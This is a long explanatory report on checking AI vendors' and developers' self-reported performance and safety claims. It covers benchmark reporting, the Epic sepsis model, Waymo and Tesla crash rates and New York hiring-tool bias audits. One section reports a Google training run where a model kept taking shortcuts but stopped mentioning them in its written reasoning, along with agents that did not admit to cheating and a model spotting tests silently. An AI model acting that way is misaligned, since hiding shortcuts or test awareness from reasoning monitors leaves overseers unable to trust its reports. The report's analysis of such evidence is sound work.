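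Even a published score may be hard to verify. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so hardly any score has a second measurement to confirm it. That party was usually an outsider rather than the model's developer. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise.

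To repeat a test, an outsider needs at least the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. On 180 pairs that both a developer and a third party had reported, developers filled in 0.0% of these fields and third parties filled in 16.6%, which is also poor. The researchers' software drew on existing databases and leaderboards, so it may have missed settings that a developer gave only in the text of a card.

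*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines whether developers test their own explanations for a model's success. It found 73 claims that a new feature of the design or training was an advance in 40 randomly chosen technical reports on models that anyone can download. For 19 of these claims, the developer had compared the model with and without the feature while holding everything else constant. For 20, other things changed at the same time, and for 34 there was no comparison. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation they relied on existed, but no person checked whether the models had interpreted the quotations correctly, so the exact counts are provisional. If a vendor credits a new "fairness module" with removing bias, a buyer can apply the same standard by asking for results with the module switched off.

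*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's summary notes that both the criteria and the list of companies changed between the two editions. The fall in the average is therefore a poor measure of how much less companies disclose. Specific cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, readers can't tell how much of a high test score comes from a model having seen the questions before.

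The index covers matters such as data and computing power as well as risk, so a company could score well on it with an unsafe product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks at safety reporting directly. The researchers searched for public information on 30 widely used agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and nothing about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the findings, but only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

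Agents for business use, the products most like the city's résumé screener, had no public information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. Their vendors mostly treated safety as data security and offered compliance certificates. A certificate that a vendor protects applicants' files from theft is not evidence that its software ranks applicants fairly.

### How a true report can mislead

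Developers can mislead readers with accurate numbers, even unintentionally, most simply through their choice of tests. Nine of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined came with scores on tests of ability, often without safety results.

The design of a test can also favour some models over others. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions whose organisers kept only those that five particular models had failed. Suppose that models A and B can each answer half of all the questions in a field, and that their mistakes are unrelated. On a test built only from questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. B's developer could then truthfully report a 50-point lead over an equally good model.

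A developer can also choose among variants of a model, which inflates the best score for the statistical reasons explained earlier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies could test many variants privately before choosing which to release, and that Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. To show how much luck was involved, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received different scores.

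The Arena's organisers replied that their policy on private testing was public, that choosing the best of several variants partly selects for real quality, and that new votes after a release gradually correct for a lucky start. Several of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised. The organisers' point about new votes holds for the long-run ranking, but a company usually announces its ranking on the day of release, when luck matters most. New votes also don't help if the company releases a different model from the one it entered. Meta publicised second place for a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but when the Arena later tested the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd.

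Developers also choose how to compare their models with other companies' models. In 22 of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample, developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere, and in only eight did they rerun the rivals' models under one set of conditions. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, but a difference between two scores may then come from the testing conditions rather than the models.

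Comparing a new model only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. Anthropic compared much of Opus 5.5's behaviour with that of Opus 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 introduced that model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose each new model scores one point lower than the last on a test with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The developer could truthfully report no significant change in every system card, even though the score would fall five points over five releases. Nothing suggests that this has happened with Claude, but a reader can rule it out only by collecting the scores from several cards and checking that the test stayed the same.

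Definitions can change too, as when IBM responded to the *Gender Shades* audit with an error rate that covered only its software's most confident answers. In a less dramatic case, Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's scores on "OSWorld", a test of how well a model operates a computer, then corrected the model's card to specify that they came from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Comparing those scores with older OSWorld results would have meant comparing two different tests. A vendor of hiring software could make a bigger change by redefining "rejection" to exclude applicants whom the software merely ranked too low for anyone to read their applications.

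Finally, a developer can leave out the denominator, as OpenAI did when it estimated political bias in ChatGPT without saying how many responses were about politics. HubSpot's Breeze, a business agent in the AI Agent Index, had undergone penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Without knowing how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded, a buyer can't tell a strong result from a weak one. Readers also need to know how many attempts are behind a published score. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards in Türkoğlu's sample mentioned more than one training run, so readers could not see how much the results would vary if the developer trained the model again.

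### What only the developer can report

Developers' reports are still useful despite these problems, because outsiders cannot observe what went into a model's training and see very little of how millions of people use it. Mengesha and colleagues relied on OpenAI's figures to estimate how common harmful conversations about self-harm are, because nobody else had any figures. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on where training data came from or how they paid and treated the people who labelled it.

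Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, since real conversations contain private information and publishing too much can help attackers or spoil future tests. Wohnig and colleagues propose a way to keep test questions secret without asking readers to rely entirely on trust. Before the test, the testers publish a *hash* of the questions and answers, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Afterward they release a random sample, which outsiders can check against the code. A match shows that nobody swapped the questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were good.

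Disclosures that go against the developer's interest deserve more weight, because a company selecting favourable results would have left them out. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model got worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low".

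Even these admissions need careful interpretation. Anthropic attributed the higher estimate to recent disclosures of incidents during hacking tests, so readers already knew something had gone wrong, and an unchanged rating would have been hard to defend. Warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise how capable it is. The report about surveillance conversations is more convincing because it wins Anthropic no customers and outsiders might never have noticed the change.

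### A model's account of its own behaviour

AI systems also describe their own behaviour. A résumé screener may give a reason for each score, such as "limited management experience", and a vendor may present these reasons as proof that the system judges people on merit. The reasons come from the system being examined, so they are self-reported evidence too. In the British government's tests of cheating, described earlier, agents did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

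Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. It can be very informative, but training, which often rewards some outputs and penalises others, can make it less so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. Google had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but in one training run the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them.

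Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone monitoring only the written reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so at least part of the apparent improvement came from the model leaving more of its shortcuts unmentioned. Dragan and Popa give the case as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This is another disclosure that only the developer could have made, because someone testing the finished model would not have known about the error or had the earlier version for comparison.

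The same difficulty affects attempts to find out whether a model recognises tests. Developers can count how often a model writes that it seems to be in one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from that model's system card in which Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on this measure. The passage adds that, according to other analysis, the model could often tell tests from real use without writing so. A falling count may therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less.

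To check a model's account, someone has to compare it with evidence of what the model did. Google had to examine the model's actions as well as its reasoning to count the shortcuts it didn't mention. The city's personnel office could make a similar comparison using the paired applications described earlier. If the screener scores "John" higher than "Joan" on identical résumés across many pairs, and attributes Joan's score to "limited management experience", the office will know that the explanation is false because John has the same experience.

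## Vendor claims compared with independent measurements

The most direct way to check a vendor's figure is for someone else to measure the same product. This happens most often in medicine, where hospitals record each patient's outcome. The best-known case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat quickly.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

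In 2021 a University of Michigan team reported that the model had an AUC of 0.63 across about 38,500 stays in its own hospital. Fierce Healthcare reports that, at the threshold the hospital used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of the other patients. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and about 159 patients without it, so only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

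Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold was a low one, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but catch even fewer than a third of the cases. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC doesn't depend on it.

Epic's and Michigan's figures probably differ because they defined sepsis differently. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities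 and discarded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. Both figures may be correct, but a hospital that wanted early warning needed Michigan's.

### Epic's other tools and its second sepsis model

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models.

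| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies | Number of outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death within months or a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

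Independent measurements supported Epic's figures for deterioration and intensive care. Differences between patient groups probably explain some of the 0.13 gap for the end-of-life model. The model scored 0.82 among 215,731 older adults in the south-eastern United States, but only 0.73 and 0.71 in two studies of cancer patients. Ranking people who are all seriously ill is harder than telling the seriously ill from the healthy.

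The first sepsis model's performance also varied by hospital. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the 11 sites in the review, all below Epic's range. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built with a different method and designed for hospitals to tune on their own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, a figure that Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) source to a Microsoft Teams meeting with the company. Their paper, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Wong and Singh worked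 on both this paper and the 2021 study that criticised the first version, which makes the favourable result more convincing.

All four health systems in the study had tuned the model first, so the study can't show how it performs untuned. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, 74% to 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

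The AUC also depends heavily on whether researchers use one score per hospital stay or assess predictions hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version, untuned, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. When they used one score per stay (the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay), the AUC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range. When they checked hour by hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

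Both analyses used the same model, patients and definition of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual per-stay method makes a model look better than it is, partly because it ignores false alarms long before sepsis begins. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, though it depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. Epic's figure for the second version has therefore held up under the usual method, but an AUC of 0.86 does not mean few false alarms.

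### Reviews of many medical tools

The Epic sepsis model became famous because hundreds of hospitals used it and the gap between its claimed and independently measured performance was large, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap. Systematic reviews are a better guide because they compare many models' results in *internal validation*, a test on data from the same source the developers used to build the model, with their results in *external validation*, a test on data from elsewhere.

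Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies that allowed a comparison between performance on internal and outside data. Performance was 6% lower on average on outside data. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and the loss was 10% or less in 78% of the studies. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports a Johns Hopkins review of 86 image-reading algorithms, in which more than 80% did worse on outside data and 24% did substantially worse. For models that predict deterioration in intensive care, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, found that AUC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies.

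The average difference between internal and external validation can be small even when individual results vary widely. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found that models caught 92% of lupus cases in studies with only internal validation and 90% in studies with external validation. But the review's 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new external study would fall, ran from 32% to 99%. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, some models that analysed brain scans did as well on external data as on internal data, while the AUC of one that analysed voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers.

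Most of the models in these reviews came from research papers, and many of their developers had nothing to sell. A modest fall in performance is therefore a normal result of moving a model to new data, and isn't evidence that a vendor has been dishonest. The average fall is probably larger than it appears in the reviews, because researchers can leave a disappointing external test unpublished. Kelly and colleagues suspected this because so many of the published results were good.

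There is less evidence on whether a vendor's money changes the results. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* compared studies with and without industry funding. In the industry-funded studies, the software caught 94% of fractures and correctly cleared 86% of patients without fractures. In the other studies, it caught 89% and cleared 90%. The margins of error overlap, and a lower threshold for flagging fractures would also produce this pattern, because it would catch more fractures but raise more false alarms. The difference is therefore weak evidence that funding made the products look better.

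Many products have never had an independent test. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and of the 131 studies of the other 29, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer. Only 27% of the studies reported the software version they tested, so a hospital often can't tell whether a result, even an independent one, applies to the version on sale.

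### Waymo, Tesla and the average driver

A car company that wants to show its system is safer than a human driver needs a human crash rate for comparison, and most of the disputes are about which rate to use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that over about 271 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo gives the difference as 55 crashes, which implies about 3 actual crashes where the human rate predicts 58. With so few crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. The reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is smaller, at 82%, but is based on far more crashes, about 78 against an expected 435.

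The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. TechSpot reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, over roughly 50 million miles. This supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less. It doesn't contradict the 95% figure, because the institute counted all crashes serious enough that drivers typically report them to the police, and most of those injure nobody seriously. But the institute used federal crash reports, which Waymo writes about its own cars, so only the analysis was independent.

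Waymo has been fairly open about what a fair comparison with human drivers requires. In a post about its first million miles without a human at the wheel, Waymo (2023) wrote that the human figures should cover only events that drivers would typically report, and that road types, traffic, weather and time of day all matter. Its current benchmark uses human crashes on surface streets and excludes motorways. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates still call the data incomplete. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver in a new car.

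Tesla's comparison has been much cruder. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, and gave a national average of one per 670,000 miles. That makes Autopilot look more than ten times safer. But Tesla mostly counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. When the federal road safety agency closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that only about 18% of crashes reported to police involve an airbag deployment. If the national average covers all police-reported crashes, it corresponds to about one airbag crash per 3.7 million miles, which reduces Tesla's advantage to a factor of about two.

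Differences in road type could account for the rest. Suppose cars crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles on other roads, and driver assistance makes no difference on either. If 90% of the assisted miles but only 30% of the unassisted miles are on motorways, the assisted cars will have 58% fewer crashes per mile. Drivers have used Autopilot mainly on motorways, and they are supposed to supervise it and take over when it struggles. Tesla's figure therefore can't show whether Autopilot prevents crashes.

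### When does a gunshot count as confirmed?

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire and alerts the police. Its vendor, SoundThinking, has advertised 97% accuracy, counting an alert as correct unless the police report a mistake. A 2024 audit by the New York City Comptroller found that 13% of alerts matched a confirmed shooting. Smart Cities Dive reported that the share was 20% in the best month the auditors examined.

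SoundThinking replied that the auditors had used the wrong metric. The objection has merit, because people can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, without any casings or witnesses to find. But the police have little reason to report every fruitless trip to the vendor as an error. The 13% is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of alerts that were real gunfire, and the 97% is closer to a maximum. For most of the alerts that make up the gap, nobody knows whether there was gunfire. Checking a random sample of alerts against street camera footage could narrow it.

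The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that SoundThinking had met the performance targets in its contract. Those targets focused on shootings that its system missed. They did not limit how many alerts could lead to no confirmed shooting, so the company could meet every target even though most of its alerts were unconfirmed.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

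FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, when other models solved less than 2% of the problems, OpenAI's Mark Chen said its new model o3 could solve over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing for each answer. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, and it scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025).

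A difference of 15 percentage points on a few hundred problems is too large to be due to chance. Business Ghana attributes OpenAI's higher figure to a version of o3 that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's result. Both of OpenAI's figures may therefore have been accurate, but the one it promoted was for a version customers couldn't buy.

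Some critics suspected that OpenAI's access to the benchmark explained the gap between its score for o3 and Epoch AI's. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, complains that OpenAI then used its copy to grade its own model. If o3 had learned those solutions in training, the released version would probably have benefited in Epoch AI's test as well, so this explains the gap poorly, but it could still have raised both scores. Comparing results on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks with results on the others would help to detect that. However, a model that solves 10% of problems would solve only about five of the 50, so the comparison could reveal only a large effect.

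Independent measurements can also be misleading. In *The Washington Post*'s 2026 test of political bias, described earlier, much of the slant in the answers from OpenAI's model came from the newspaper's own instructions. The set-up of an independent test therefore deserves as much scrutiny as that of a vendor's test.

### Telling the causes apart

The reasons a vendor's claims differ from independent measurements matter to a buyer because each has a different remedy. A hospital can quickly fix a badly chosen threshold, but it can't change its patient population if that differs from the one the vendor tested on.

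| Cause of the gap | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Different population | End-of-life predictions for cancer patients | Test the product on the kind of cases the vendor used |
| Different definition | Sepsis dated from billing codes and treatment; "accurate" gunshot alerts | Calculate both measures from the same records |
| Different settings or version | o3 with more computing | Repeat the test with the vendor's settings |
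| Test material seen in training | Possible for o3, but unproven | Compare scores on old questions and equally hard new ones |
| Chance | Waymo's three serious crashes | Look at the margin of error, then test again |
| Misstatement | A claim with no adequate test behind it | Demand the data behind the figure |

Several causes can operate together, as they did with the first sepsis model. Misstatement is the hardest for an outsider to establish, because ruling out innocent explanations usually requires the vendor's own records, which regulators can demand.

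### Action against false claims

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the software as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than a coin toss.

The claimed and measured accuracy differed partly because they covered different kinds of text. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado's model could effectively classify only academic writing, although the company claimed to have developed the product on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado could have limited its accuracy claim to academic essays, but the FTC alleged that it applied the claim to text in general, which made it false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

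The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado also had to email customers about the settlement. The company did not formally admit wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop.

Regulators have also challenged claims about bias and medical safety. In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision of advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without the evidence to support this. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing.

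In the two FTC cases, the agency only had to allege that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim, not establish the product's true accuracy. Buyers can apply the same test by asking for the evidence before they sign. A vendor's clean record with regulators offers little reassurance, because regulators have pursued only a handful of such cases among thousands of AI products.

### How far to discount a vendor's number

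Nobody has established how much to discount vendors' claims in general. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of claims and remeasure each product. Instead, they remeasure products that are popular, easy to obtain or already under suspicion, and the gap between claimed and measured results may be larger or smaller for these products than for the rest.

Even a reliable average of the gap between vendor and independent figures would be of limited use to a buyer, because the gap varies so much between products. A hospital that subtracted 0.10 from every AUC Epic reported would have marked down the deterioration model too much and the missed-appointments model too little. Vendors that expected a standard reduction could also inflate their figures to offset it, which would penalise honest vendors.

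How much to discount a vendor's claim also depends on the metric's scale. If an AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the figure drops by 19%, but the model loses half of its advantage over chance, which is 0.50. It therefore makes little sense to apply the same percentage discount to an AUC, a crash rate and a mathematics test score.

For a medical prediction model, a fall of about 0.04 in AUC is ordinary, and a fall of 0.15 has happened often enough that a hospital should plan for it. The exact AUC matters little if the product would still be worth buying after the larger fall, but a hospital should test the product before buying it if it would be worth buying only at the advertised AUC. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run medical prediction models silently, recording the scores without showing them to staff, until they know how well the models work locally.

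There are no comparable reviews of hiring software, and the medical averages are a poor guide to it. The city's personnel office could run its own silent trial by using the résumé screener on 200 past applications that experienced recruiters have already assessed carefully. The trial would estimate how often the software and the recruiters agree, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is too imprecise to tell 90% from 93%, but the office could easily detect that a product advertised at 98% achieves only 53%.

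## Audits paid for by the audited company

When a buyer doubts a vendor's own figures, the vendor may offer an audit report in which an outside firm found no problem. Usually the vendor or one of its customers chose and paid that firm. An honest and competent auditor can still produce a misleading report under this arrangement, because the client makes many of the decisions that determine what the report contains.

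### How a client can shape the result

Suppose the résumé vendor commissions an audit before meeting the city's personnel office. The vendor and the auditor sign a contract that sets the question, the standard and the fee. The vendor exports some of its records, and the auditor analyses them and sends back a draft. The vendor points out factual errors, receives the final report and decides whether to show it to anyone.

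The contract could limit the audit to men and women applying for engineering jobs. A finding of "no evidence of sex bias" might then be true, but it would not cover nurses or older applicants. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* to treat a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole. They warn that an audit can easily cover a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one.

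The vendor can also ask several audit firms how they would handle borderline results, then hire the most lenient one. Every firm learns from this that being lenient helps it win contracts, even if nobody lies.

The client gains further influence by supplying the data. Suppose one employer uses the software on 4,500 men and 4,500 women and selects 20% of each group. A second employer, with 500 of each, selects 20% of the men and 12% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.6. If the auditor pools the two employers' records, the ratio is 0.96, and the second employer can truthfully cite an audit with that result.

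Finally, the client can decide what to publish. If a product's true impact ratio is about at the 0.8 threshold, an audit of one sample has roughly an even chance of finding a ratio above it. A vendor that commissions three audits on separate samples has about an 88% chance of getting at least one it can advertise.

### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue sells video interviews and other hiring assessments that software scores. In January 2021 it announced that an audit by ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. The audit had covered only one ready-made assessment for people at the start of their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it didn't support a conclusion about HireVue's assessments in general. The audit also didn't examine the analysis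 of applicants' faces, the feature that had drawn the most criticism and that HireVue was dropping. People had to accept restrictions on using the report before they could read it.

Pymetrics, which assessed job applicants through computer games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its software. The researchers had access to the source code, which is more than most auditors of hiring tools get. They checked pymetrics's claim that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule for race and gender before a client used it, and found that the claim was true. Critics pointed out that the researchers had not checked whether the games predicted job performance. Software that picked applicants at random would also pass the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics employees were named as co-authors on the published paper.

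Both audits may be correct within their scope. The pymetrics audit is much stronger evidence because the researchers examined the software and published their method, but it covers only a narrow claim.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place in the world to make bias audits of commercial hiring software compulsory. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023, sets out the main duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use such a tool only if:

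- the tool has had a bias audit within the past year;
- information about the audit is publicly available;
- the employer has given applicants or employees certain notices.

The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the company or the outcome, but the employer can choose and pay the auditor. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit has to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It need not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply. Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, under its amended Human Rights Act (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

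For tools that give scores, the New York audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, though, and a stricter cut-off can change the result. Suppose men's and women's scores follow equally wide bell curves, with the men's average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. If equal numbers of men and women apply, 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule in the audit. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% will take about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.66, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

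*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules under the law let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision. An auditor can use this freedom to do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a team that has published audits under the law, adds checks on how the organisation controls the risk of unequal outcomes and how it decides which harms to address first. But a client that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for these extra checks.

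### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these audits in the autumn of 2023 as a determined job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

According to the study, nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a tool of this kind, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, be withholding an audit, or have posted one somewhere the students didn't look. An employer with no visible notice might have emailed it to applicants. The researchers call this uncertainty *null compliance*.

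Employers have great freedom to decide they are exempt. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one says its recruiters' opinions count for more. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply.

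There is also direct evidence of selective reporting. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer in the sample had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but their data are what one would expect if employers were doing so.

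The law gives employers a reason to hide such results. A posted audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The theoretical maximum fine for not posting is $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might well advise a client with a bad audit that breaking the transparency law is less risky than posting the results.

### Inside the posted audits

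More audits appeared over the next year. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the nine ratios out of 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit may report more than a dozen ratios, some for very small groups, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. Some of those low ratios will be due to chance. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men and women overall.

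Many audits also lacked some of the data their numbers depend on. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, the people with missing data far outnumbered those in the analysis. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being compared, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. If these applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

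About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group nearly the same result however biased the product is, so such an audit provides no evidence about the product's bias.

When an audit pooled records from several employers, readers usually couldn't tell how many came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted reports on HireVue tools, and the reports appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling is legal and may explain the repetition, but clean audits of one tool from four employers may amount to a single piece of evidence.

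Auditors didn't always apply the law's formula the same way. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. One auditor marked tools "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing mark.

### The state's review of enforcement

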